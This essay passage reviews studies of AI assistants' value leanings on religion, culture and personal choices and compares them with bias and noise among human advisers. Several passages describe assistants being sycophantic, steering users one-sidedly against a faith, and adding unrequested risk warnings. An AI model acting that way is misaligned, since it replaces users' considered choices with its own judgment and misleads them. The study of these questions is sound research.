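For the advice form, Pourdavood collected 55 replies with no mention of a country and another 660 in which the user first said they were in one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Another instance of Claude then read each reply and placed its implied stance on the survey's scale. Naming a country changed the stance by only 0.108 standard deviations on average, and by convention even 0.2 counts as small.

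That average may hide some movement, because a more traditional answer is a higher number on some questions and a lower one on others, so shifts can cancel out. A simple count avoids this problem. Pourdavood could compare 545 pairs of question and country with survey data, and the stance didn't change in 407 of them. Of the other 138, 83 moved towards the named country's average and 55 moved away.

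The coding model also sorted the replies by how they gave advice. A reply counted as deferring if it explicitly left the matter to the user's own culture or values.

| Domain | Deferring | Evenly balanced | Balanced but leaning | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and family | 0.0% | 3.3% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| Tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Political authority | 1.5% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 20.8% |
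| Religion and values | 3.8% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 17.7% |
| Moral justifiability | 8.5% | 2.3% | 76.2% | 13.1% |
| Economic values | 5.4% | 3.1% | 82.3% | 9.2% |
| All replies | 3.5% | 5.3% | 61.4% | 29.8% |

The differences between domains suggest where a user with unusual commitments is most likely to meet resistance. Claude was fairly guarded about religion and contested moral questions such as abortion, but on gender and family it gave direct advice four times out of five and never deferred. If this pattern holds in other conversations, a couple who want the husband to head their household might meet more resistance than a user who wants to pray more.

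The low rate of deferral is weaker evidence than it looks, because the users in these dilemmas were asking for advice. People who ask for advice usually want the adviser to favor one option, so deferring would often have been unhelpful.

Pourdavood also checked whether the survey instructions had created the lean. Without them, the model refused 44.4% of the time, up from 14.9%, but its answers to the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instructions correlated at 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave answers that correlated with Sonnet's at 0.96. So the lean probably comes from training, although the test can't separate the effect of Anthropic's constitution from that of the training text.

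The refusals are hard to interpret. Claude readily disagreed that men make better leaders but often declined to say whether it believed in God. Those refusals don't necessarily show coolness towards religion. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values in English and Russian, warns against treating refusals as signs of values, because they partly reflect regulation and companies' safety policies.

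### Why a lean is not yet a discount

Giving sex before marriage a 10 means having no objection to people who have it, which doesn't imply any objection to people who wait. An assistant with this standard could give excellent help to the woman in the devout town who won't move in with her boyfriend before the wedding, since an adviser who thinks nearly everything is permissible has no reason to think waiting is impermissible. She has a problem only if the assistant also considers waiting unwise or unhealthy, and asking it whether premarital sex is justifiable can't show that.

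The advice form comes closer to showing whether Claude discounts people's choices, but its users are still deciding. An observer needs someone who has already made a competent choice and wants help with it, like the auditor with her resignation letter. Pourdavood's parent is torn about how to respond to his son, so he has not yet made a choice that Claude could discount.

The finding about countries is also easy to misread. One sentence naming a country gives an assistant little context, as Pourdavood points out, and a fuller description of the user's norms might have changed the advice more. But it isn't obvious that a user's country should change the advice at all. A man writing from Egypt may be an atheist, and an assistant that changed its answer because of his address would be guessing. The auditor needs an assistant to respond to the values she has stated, not to infer them from where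 she lives. Pourdavood didn't test how assistants respond to stated values.

The study also has smaller problems. Claude coded its own replies, and because of a technical limitation it couldn't see the dilemma each reply answered. A human coder checked 40 of the replies and agreed with Claude almost perfectly, but Pourdavood notes that the two might share a Western outlook. Each dilemma had only one wording. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 are no longer current, and later studies of newer models differ too much in design to count as replications.

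### Whether other models lean the same way

The auditor could get a useful second opinion by switching to another company's assistant if the two leaned in different directions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that assistants lean the same way. The team, most of whom work at Meta, compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

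The comparison used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips. For each request, people chose among four replies. Two took opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from the model Llama 3.3. The analysis focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other runs from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

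Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences in every country were spread over all four combinations of high and low scores on the two value dimensions. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their responses were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human preference scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The exact figure depends on choices in the analysis. The main results exclude every case where someone preferred Llama's ordinary reply, which may remove some of the evidence that people like what models normally produce. Another model classified the replies, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on examples with known labels. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security. Still, such a uniform result on ordinary English requests would be surprising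 if the companies' models had independent standards.

The models could write the missing replies. When four replies were drawn separately from one model, an average of only 15% of the sets included at least one traditional reply. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. So a user who asks the same question again will probably get the same lean, but one who asks for a different outlook may well get it. A devout user may know to ask for one, but someone who doesn't suspect a lean has no reason to.

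Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how information about a user's country affects newer models' answers to 101 survey questions. In one condition, they told the model the user's country. In another, they asked it to predict how someone from that country would answer. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the answers moved from the model's ordinary English answers and how much closer they came to those of real people in that country.

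| Model | Movement when told the user's country | Gain in closeness when told the user's country | Gain in closeness when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

The answers did change, so these models are not as fixed as Pourdavood's results might suggest. Part of the change comes from language, since the researchers also asked the questions in the local language. But most of the change brought the answers no closer to what people in the country think. The models' answers started more than 0.3 away from those people's views, and naming the user's country reduced that distance by 0.038 at best. GPT-5.4 came much closer when it had to predict people's answers, so it evidently has information about their values that it doesn't use when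 it answers their questions. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should.

### Arranged marriage and a wife's career

A model's survey answers may differ from the advice it gives, so for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas in which personal wishes conflict with family, community or authority. The study posed them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries, and two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than survey data from the user's country would predict. The gap was 0.89 for Claude, 0.92 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Gemini.

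The gap depended heavily on the subject. It was 1.85 for a wife whose husband wants her to leave her job and 1.78 for an arranged marriage, but close to zero for someone choosing between a religious festival and a professional opportunity, even though that dilemma sets faith against a career.

The result for arranged marriage is weaker evidence of discounting than it first appears. The user in that dilemma feels no emotional connection to the proposed spouse and has already told the family so. The wife says she doesn't want to give up her career. An adviser will get a high score for individualism just by taking these users' own wishes seriously.

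None of the ten users has already chosen the communal option. A better test would use the case of a woman who likes the man her parents have found, has met him several times, and asks for help explaining the match to sceptical friends. The replies in the study strongly emphasised personal autonomy, which one scoring model rated at about 4.6 out of 5. That emphasis could help her, because the decision is hers, or hurt her, if the assistant assumes that nobody freely lets their parents choose. The ten dilemmas can't show which effect it would have.

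Another weakness of the headline figure is that it subtracts a rescaled national average from a model's rating of a piece of advice, as if both were in the same units. *GYROval* does not place models on the usual map of countries because of a similar mismatch.

Jeripity Venkata also found that stating a country made the advice more collectivist, by about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations depending on the model, several times the effect in Pourdavood. However, the comparison used only ten baseline replies per model, the models scoring the replies knew each user's country, and the uncertainty range for Claude included zero effect. It therefore remains unsettled whether a user's country changes the substance of advice.

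### Differences between versions and languages

Anthropic has access to real conversations, which outside researchers lack. Its *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used Claude to label the values in 309,815 conversations in which people had brought Claude subjective tasks. The sample was split equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. The researchers then reduced hundreds of values to four axes, which capture 15% of the variation.

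The most important axis for the auditor runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution about risk and harm. Opus 4.7 was the most cautious model and often warned users of risks they hadn't asked about. Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential. Among languages, Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations from the average towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference.

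An assistant can discount a way of life by giving unrequested warnings, so the auditor might find more discounting with Opus 4.7. But Anthropic didn't compare how Claude treats different ways of life. If Opus 4.7 warns the would-be nun and the would-be sailor equally often, it is more cautious but treats neither way of life worse than the other.

The study complicates the idea that one assistant applies one standard. Two people who use Claude may be using different versions in different languages, and an error may affect only English speakers on one version. This makes errors somewhat less correlated across users. It also means that a community's treatment can change overnight when a company replaces a model. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not deliberately choose some of these differences.

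### Twenty models on changes of faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for religious minorities. A simulated user says they have belonged to one religion all their life, now feel drawn to another, and would like the assistant's thoughts. The researchers sent this message to 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious groups (counting atheists and agnostics). GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters.

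Unlike the others, this design changes only the religions and keeps the rest of the wording the same, so a general habit of urging caution can't produce a difference between religions.

Nearly all the models discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged Witnesses to leave. The odds that a model supported joining were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it supported leaving were 58% higher. In one of the harshest replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up failed prophecies and the harms that former members report to a Jewish user drawn to the Witnesses, and said the organisation had "serious documented problems". The human raters gave this reply an average score of 1.2.

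Open disagreement alone doesn't discount the user's choice, since the user asked for an opinion. If people who leave the Witnesses often lose contact with their families, a careful adviser would mention it whatever her values. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias, because models may be responding to real differences between religions, such as how much commitment they require, how they affect family life and how open they are to new members. But a reply that scores near 1 probably includes little about why people join, and that one-sidedness is steering even if every fact is true. The researchers also report that the overall pattern held when the phrasing changed, including in a version where the user had already decided.

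The results also indicate that the correlation of errors between companies differs from group to group, so a single value of $\rho$ for all minorities would miss these differences. A person drawn to the Witnesses would gain little by asking a second assistant, but a person drawn to Buddhism might gain a lot, since GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two other models disfavoured it while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it. For nine of the 14 groups, fewer than three quarters of the models agreed on a direction. Differences between religions accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions accounted for another 21%.

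Catholicism did best, and on average the models' answers supported leaving atheism more than joining it. The results therefore don't fit a general bias against religion either. The secular tone that Zhang and colleagues found in replies to everyday requests evidently doesn't predict what a model will advise about religion. This might reassure the auditor somewhat, although support for Catholicism doesn't imply support for enclosure for life.

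Several of the same researchers also tested whether models leave religion out of their replies. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage, and checked whether the replies mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models scored about the same, but Grok 4.20 was a notable exception.

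The figure overstates the general problem because the researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans on a pool of 343 questions and kept only the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' replies differed most. The scoring may also have been strict, since one reply that Wingate and colleagues print as an example of silence suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". Leaving prayer out of an answer to someone who hasn't mentioned religion is not discounting, since that person has made no religious choice. But it could still give a grieving believer less useful help than a grieving secular user.

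None of these studies measures a discount rate directly, because none compares how well an assistant helps matched groups of people carry out choices they have already made. They also don't report results for people who have chosen celibacy or an open marriage. The figures of 30% for would-be nuns and 8% for would-be sailors and polar researchers are invented, and the real ones could be close together or far apart.

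### Guessing a user's religion

An assistant can also err in the opposite direction, by assuming too much about what religious people want. For *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 short emails in mid-2025. Each email was from a financial adviser to a client, about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or nothing in particular, in all 16 combinations.

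Only 13% to 18% of the emails, depending on the model, contained no religious language. This counts as bias in the study, but in 15 of the 16 combinations the prompt mentioned at least one religion, which could reasonably serve as a cue to refer to it. When neither person had a stated religion, the emails never mentioned one.

When the prompt gave the adviser's religion but not the client's, the model's email drew on the adviser's faith in 21 of 27 cases, offering financial advice in the language of stewardship, dharma or halal investment. Khan and colleagues studied only the wording, so their results don't show whether the recommendations also changed.

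This fault differs from discounting because the model hasn't judged anyone's choice to be mistaken, but it can do similar damage. The man in the earlier example would not pay interest and needed an assistant that planned within that rule. His cousin, also Muslim, may have no objection to a mortgage and want the cheapest one. An assistant that steers the cousin towards an Islamic contract has replaced his choice with that of his community, in which he is a minority.

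Assistants may also stereotype by nationality. Jeripity Venkata found advice more collectivist than the survey would predict for only one country, Japan, which might reflect an outdated picture of Japanese life in the models' training data. So a company that makes its assistant more responsive to labels to prevent discounting could end up with more stereotyping. What the user has said about the particular decision is a better signal. The auditor's four visits to the convent in two years are much more informative than the word "Catholic".

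### Assistants that affirm whatever users say

People often complain that AI assistants are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. This seems to contradict the worry that an assistant's value judgments can weigh against minority ways of life, because if an assistant praises every plan, it will praise the auditor's too.

Israelsen and colleagues provide some support for this. They averaged each model's scores over all proposed changes of faith and found that every model except Anthropic's leaned toward encouraging the change. They suggest that sycophancy may be the reason. Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage changes of faith in general.

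An encouraging average counts against the idea that assistants discount unusual choices across the board, but they may still discount particular ones. Suppose an assistant gives an encouraging 5 to anyone drawn to one of 13 religions and a discouraging 2 to anyone drawn to a fourteenth. Its average across the religions is about 4.8, well above the neutral 4, even though it discourages everyone drawn to the fourteenth. The actual results follow this pattern for the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom even generally encouraging models disfavoured.

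The models were also not always sycophantic. In Jeripity Venkata's workplace dilemma, the user is certain that a manager's decision is wrong and knows a better approach, but all three models tended to advise caution. Where the advice did match the user's wishes, as with the arranged marriage, it is impossible to tell whether the models favoured individual choice or merely agreed with the reluctance the user had expressed.

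That ambiguity could affect people who are committed but nervous. The auditor may be settled in her decision and still write, a week before she resigns, that she is afraid of missing her friends. An assistant that affirms whatever it hears might affirm the fear and suggest waiting another year, giving her considered choice less weight than a passing mood.

Agreement can also come at the expense of someone outside the conversation. Suppose a man tells an assistant that his wife has become devout. She spends her Sundays at church and gives it a tenth of her own salary, and he wants help writing a message that will make her stop. A sycophantic assistant tells him that his frustration is understandable and drafts a message calling her faith an unhealthy obsession. It has now treated her choices about her own time and money as mistaken, although she never asked for its opinion. (If the money came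 from their joint savings, the decision would be partly his, and taking his side would not necessarily discount hers.)

The discount rate defined earlier would miss this case because it counts only choices that people bring to the adviser themselves. Sycophancy could produce a reassuringly low rate for devout users while the assistant helped other people wear down devout spouses, parents and children. But a firm commitment to tolerance may sometimes protect the absent person, such as a gay son whose parent asks Claude for advice.

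A sycophantic assistant that sided with every user equally would also take the devout wife's side if she were the one complaining, about a husband who won't come to church. Whether one group loses overall would then depend on how often each group asks. If 100 couples have this quarrel, and the secular partner consults the assistant in 70 of them and the devout partner in the other 30, the assistant sides against the devout partner 70 times and the secular partner 30 times. This imbalance would arise even if the assistant applied no value standard, and it would reverse if devout partners asked more often.

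None of the studies above tested an assistant on the same quarrel told from both sides, so there is no measurement of how often assistants do this or which group it affects more.

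## How varied the errors of human advisers are

The earlier calculations compared one assistant with a large, varied pool of human advisers whose errors were independent. Real pools may be less varied. Careers counsellors, doctors and therapists often study the same textbooks and come from similar backgrounds, so if one of them undervalues convent life, the next may too.

### Bias and noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish bias from noise. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. Sibony gives the example of a kitchen renovation. Everybody underestimates how long it will take, and the average shortfall is the bias. People's estimates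 also differ from one another, and that variation is the noise.

If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the errors of $n$ people and $\bar{e}$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \bar{e}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2$$

The left side is the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy. The right side adds the square of the bias to the square of the noise. If three estimates are too low by four, two and zero weeks, the bias is two weeks, so its square is 4. The square of the noise is about 2.7, which brings the mean squared error to about 6.7. Noise adds as much to the mean squared error as a bias of the same size, which is one reason to reduce it.

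Expert judgments within an organisation tend to vary more than the organisation expects. At one insurance company, underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) also discusses criminal sentencing. In one experiment, two randomly chosen judges gave sentences 3.5 years apart for a crime with an average sentence of seven years.

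A defendant cannot choose his judge, so noise just makes his outcome depend on which judge he happens to get. Noise protects the auditor only because she can leave one careers counsellor for another. If her employer assigned her one counsellor and she could consult nobody else, she would be in the defendant's position.

Even then, more opinions reduce only noise. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman as expecting that having twelve underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise but leave the bias. If every counsellor believes that a convent wastes a degree, consulting twelve of them will not correct that bias for the auditor. A profession's overall average can also hide its bias about people like her, which is the bias that matters to her. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*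 gives the similar example of judges who are consistently too harsh on certain types of crime.

The source of the noise also matters. Suppose a fifth of the counsellors in one town always discount the choice to enter a convent, while in another town every counsellor does so one day in five, depending on mood. A woman who picks a counsellor at random faces a 20% risk in either town. If the convent kept a list of helpful counsellors, using it would remove almost all of the risk in the first town but none in the second, where she could instead try the same counsellor again next week.

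### Financial advisers and their own tastes

Finance offers unusually good data on how advisers differ, because the records show both what a client is like and what the adviser did. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used records of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients to study why some clients hold more of their investments in shares than others. Clients' traits, including age, income and tolerance for risk, explained only 12% of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th meant holding 20 percentage points more in shares.

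To test whether clients simply pick advisers who share their tastes, the researchers looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. So the advisers were shaping the portfolios, and their own tastes seem to have been part of the reason. An earlier version of *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) included data on many advisers' personal investments. For every extra 10 percentage points that an adviser held in shares, the clients held about 2.5 points more, after allowing for the clients' own traits.

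The advisers did respond to their clients to some extent. Clients with the least tolerance for risk held 40% in shares on average, and those with the most held 80%. But an adviser's habits clearly affect clients who don't share them. Many advisers will pull a Muslim saver who won't pay interest towards their own way of handling money. Because their habits differ, though, one of them may avoid interest too, and he will be fine if he can find that adviser.

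Canadian financial advisers mostly erred in the same direction when choosing funds. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The advisers bought similar funds for themselves, with average annual charges of 2.44%, against 2.35% for their clients. This suggests that they weren't recommending expensive funds just to earn commissions, as critics often say advisers do. After costs, both groups did about 3% a year worse than passive benchmarks, which follow the market. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they sincerely believed that actively managed funds do better and were not doing it to impress clients.

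These advisers still differed. An adviser who bought whatever had recently gone up tended to have clients who did the same. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in a draft of the same paper, ranked advisers by the performance of their own portfolios. Clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.2% a year less than clients of the top tenth. On a rough comparison, a client who switched from one of the worst advisers to one of the best would have made up less than half of the 3% shortfall. The rest was bias that switching advisers could not remove.

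### Doctors and therapists

Doctors' moral views are a more direct test, because they concern how people should live. Curlin, Lawrence and colleagues (2007), in *Religion, Conscience, and Controversial Clinical Practices*, asked a random sample of US physicians what a doctor who morally objects to a legal treatment must still do for the patient. Of the 1,144 who replied, 86% thought that the doctor must present all the options, and 71% thought that the doctor must refer the patient to a willing colleague. Religious doctors, men and doctors with objections of their own were less likely to accept these duties. The university's summary, UChicago Medicine's *Conscience, religion alter how doctors tell patients about options* (2007), reports that 17% of the doctors objected to sedating dying patients into unconsciousness, while 52% objected to abortion after failed contraception.

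When a doctor has a religious objection to an option that a secular patient may want, she can explain her objection and make a referral without discounting the patient's choice. But if she doesn't mention the option, she has in effect made the decision herself, and the patient may never find out.

About 14% of the doctors rejected the duty to present all options or were undecided about it. If patients met doctors at random, about 2% would see two such doctors in a row. But doctors with similar convictions may cluster, for example in a church-run hospital, and a second opinion there is less useful. Curlin suggests that patients ask their doctors in advance where they stand. This helps patients who know what to ask about, but not those who have never heard of a treatment.

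The survey measured what doctors thought they should do, and their behaviour may differ. In *The Association Between Religion and Healthcare Professionals’ Attitudes Towards the Conscience Clause*, a preliminary survey from Poland, only 13 of 128 religious health professionals and 5 of 172 others had ever invoked their right to refuse on grounds of conscience. Doctors' principles may also be unsettled. *Physicians’ beliefs about conscience in medicine* (Lawrence and Curlin, 2009) found that 42% of physicians thought they were never obliged to do what they believed was wrong and 22% thought they sometimes were, while 36% agreed with both statements. If those doctors' conduct is equally changeable, some of the noise lies within individual doctors, and a community's list of helpful doctors will be less reliable.

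A patient's own values may change during psychotherapy. In 1955, the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients whose views on sex, aggression and authority he had measured before and after treatment. The patients who improved most had moved towards their therapists' values, while those who did not improve tended to move away. Later researchers often found some convergence too, but they disagreed about what it meant. A patient who arrives believing that she deserves her husband's violence should probably end up closer to her therapist's view. But a therapist who also judges whether patients have improved may count agreement with himself as recovery. The link between convergence and improvement does seem to be stronger when therapists rate the improvement.

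Surveys in the United States have found psychologists to be much less religious than the public. A devout client there who picks a therapist at random is therefore more likely to move towards secular values than a secular client is to move towards devout ones. Convergence would put little pressure on any group if therapists' values were as varied as their clients'. A devout client can avoid this pressure by choosing a therapist of her own faith, if there is one nearby whom she can afford.

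### Employers and the difficulty of avoiding bias

An experiment on hiring separates bias from noise especially clearly, although employers judge applicants rather than advise them. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies. They assigned names and other details at random, so that differences in the response would reflect the employer. The table shows the average gap in contact rates and how much it varied between companies.

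| Comparison | Average gap (percentage points) | Standard deviation between companies |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding over Black-sounding names | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Applicants under 40 over older applicants | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Men compared with women | about 0 | 2.7 |

Discrimination by sex was close to noise without bias. Some companies favoured women and others favoured men, so an applicant who lost out at one might gain at another. Discrimination by race involved both noise and bias. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, but the researchers could not rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly. A Black applicant who avoided the worst employers would reduce the penalty, but might never find an employer that favoured Black applicants and so offset the rest.

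The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1957 that if only a few employers are biased, workers can escape prejudice by going to the others. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, note that job seekers cannot do this without knowing which companies are biased. They graded 97 companies using an experiment with about 84,000 applications. In the simplest version of the grading, the proportional gap between white and Black applicants averaged 24% among companies with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. An individual applicant sees only a few rejections, and each could have an innocent explanation. The auditor is in much the same position after three lukewarm conversations with counsellors.

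Kline and colleagues also found that racial gaps were much smaller at companies where replies came from fewer phone numbers, which suggests a central hiring office. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may differ in other ways. Still, it is evidence in favour of a shared standard, and against assuming that people from a disfavoured group do better when many different people decide independently.

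### Psychiatry and homosexuality

Sometimes almost a whole profession makes the same error. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first two editions of its diagnostic manual, in 1952 and 1968. Many doctors had regarded it as an illness since the nineteenth century. A man who told his psychiatrist that he wanted to build a life with his partner was likely to hear that the wish was a symptom. Some patients received electric shocks or drugs that made them vomit, intended to change their desires. This was discounting in its clearest form, because the diagnosis allowed a psychiatrist to treat a choice he disliked as proof that the patient could not choose well.

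Psychiatrists shared the error for several reasons. The manual gave them a common label. Psychoanalysis dominated their training in the United States in mid-century, and most American analysts traced homosexuality to a damaged childhood. Freud, however, had written in 1935 that it was not an illness. Psychiatrists also saw a misleading sample of gay people, mainly those who were unhappy or had been sent for treatment by a court or their family. And a gay psychiatrist who spoke openly risked his career, so colleagues rarely heard from the people best placed to correct them.

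In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study that avoided the misleading sample by recruiting men who were not in therapy. She matched 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men for age, education and intelligence. Experts in personality testing examined the men's test results without knowing which men were gay. They could not reliably tell the groups apart and rated them as about equally well adjusted.

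The classification remained for another 16 years. Activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer told his colleagues he was gay while wearing a mask and speaking through a microphone that distorted his voice. Robert Spitzer, who worked on the association's classification, met activists and came to favour defining a mental disorder as a condition that normally causes distress or impairs a person's life. Homosexuality did not meet that definition, and the board voted to remove the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents forced a referendum, and in 1974 about 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. A narrower diagnosis, for people distressed about their orientation, remained in the manual until 1987.

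Psychiatrists disagreed with one another in those years, but this was little help to a patient who didn't know which ones dissented. He couldn't easily find support outside medicine either, since most American states criminalized sex between men and most churches condemned it. Doctors, judges and clergy had different reasons for their views, but their errors were still correlated.

### Deaf education after Milan

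In September 1880, an international congress of educators met in Milan to decide how schools should teach deaf children. The delegates resolved, by a vote usually given as 160 to 4, that speech was superior to signs, and they recommended teaching children to speak and read lips without any signing. Nearly all the delegates were hearing. Most came from Italy and France, and the small American delegation was among the few to object.

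The congress had no power over schools, and some had already begun teaching through speech. But its resolutions gave the oral method great authority, and the method spread across Europe and North America. By about 1920, roughly 80% of deaf pupils in the United States were in classes without signing. Many children learned little in these classes because they spent years practising sounds they could not hear.

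Supporters of the method sincerely thought that they were helping. They believed that signing was a primitive substitute for language and that it cut deaf people off from everyone else. To a deaf adult who had married, worked and made friends in sign language, that isolation looked like a community. (Since schooling concerns children, the ban on signing was not in itself discounting as defined here. But educators also dismissed deaf adults' judgment about the value of their own way of life.)

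The policy also removed the people most likely to notice that it was failing. Schools that forbade signing had little use for deaf teachers, whose share of the teaching staff in American schools for the deaf fell from about 40% in 1870 to about 15% by the end of the First World War. When a pupil failed to learn speech, a hearing teacher could blame the child's intelligence, so the failure didn't count as evidence against the method.

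Deaf people kept sign language alive in families, in clubs and in dormitories after lessons, where the schools' authority did not reach. The National Association of the Deaf, founded by deaf Americans in the year of the Milan congress, defended signing and began filming skilled signers in 1910. Some institutions also continued to sign, including what is now Gallaudet University in Washington. Segregated schools for Black deaf children in the American South often did too, largely because the authorities made less effort to impose the favoured method on them.

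These exceptions later provided the evidence against the policy. In 1960, William Stokoe, who taught English at Gallaudet, published an analysis of American Sign Language that treated it as a real language with its own structure. Other researchers found that deaf children with deaf parents, many of whom had signed from infancy, often did better at school than those with hearing parents. American schools began to bring signing back around 1970, about 90 years after Milan. The international congress did not formally reject the 1880 resolutions until it met in Vancouver in 2010.

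### One assistant compared with many advisers

These cases show that a human profession can be as biased against a group as any assistant might be. The evidence on how much errors vary from one adviser to another is mixed. Financial advisers differ a great deal in how much risk they take with clients' money but much less in their preference for expensive funds. The large employers differed more in their bias by sex than in their bias by race. Assuming that human advisers err independently is therefore too generous to them, particularly on questions they already answer one way because of their training or social class.

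Assistants differ less from one another than human advisers do on some of the same questions. Nearly all the models that Israelsen and colleagues tested disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. Among a few hundred doctors, lawyers and teachers, a Witness would probably find some who were friendly to her faith and a few who shared it. She can switch assistants more easily than she can change doctors, but she has a narrower range of views to choose from.

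The range of subjects that one assistant covers is also new. A psychiatrist in 1960 could misjudge a gay man's state of mind, but he didn't write the man's job applications or advise him on his lease. One assistant may help the auditor with every part of her plan, while varied human advisers would at least be prejudiced about different things.

Human advisers can know much more about a person than an assistant does. An aunt who has watched the auditor make decisions for 24 years can tell ordinary nerves from real doubt, which an assistant may struggle to do from one anxious message. But advisers don't always use what they know. The Canadian financial advisers had their clients' answers about risk and still gave them portfolios that reflected the advisers' own tastes. People who know us well may also have a stake in what we do. The auditor's parents want her to keep her job, and a teenager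 who is losing his faith may have good reasons not to confide in the family priest. An assistant has no family interest in either decision, and it won't tell the teenager's parents what he said.

Professionals, unlike an assistant, are also personally accountable. Patients can complain to a licensing board or sue, and a lawyer with a bad reputation loses clients. These safeguards work best against an adviser who falls below the standards of the profession. They fail when the standard itself is wrong, because a psychiatrist who treated homosexuality as an illness in 1965 was acting in line with his training and diagnostic manual. Rules against conflicts of interest have a similar gap, since Canadian advisers who bought for themselves the same costly funds they recommended to clients had no dishonest motive for the rules to remove. With an assistant, one company is responsible for the standard,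 so critics know whom to blame. But a user who gets a slightly flat application letter has little to complain about.

Psychiatrists took 21 years to remove the error from their manual, and signing took about 90 years to return to American classrooms. A company can replace a model in months, but only after it learns of the error and accepts that it is one. In both professions, people who did not share the dominant standard brought about the change. Hooker studied men whom psychiatrists never saw, and deaf families kept using the language that schools had banned. Noise within the professions also helped, because it meant a few psychiatrists and teachers already disagreed. With an assistant, the disagreement has to come from its users, outside researchers or the company's own staff.

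### People without a choice of adviser

Many people don't have varied human advisers. They can't afford a good therapist or financial planner, and a small town may have one doctor and one pastor. A convert to a religion that nobody around him practises may have no one to ask.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty villages have one doctor each, and that ten of these doctors always discount a certain competent choice while the other forty never do. Doctors as a group vary, and the average rate of discounting is 20%. But each village is already a monoculture because it has only one doctor, so everyone in the ten villages who makes this choice has it discounted, and the forty doctors elsewhere don't help them.

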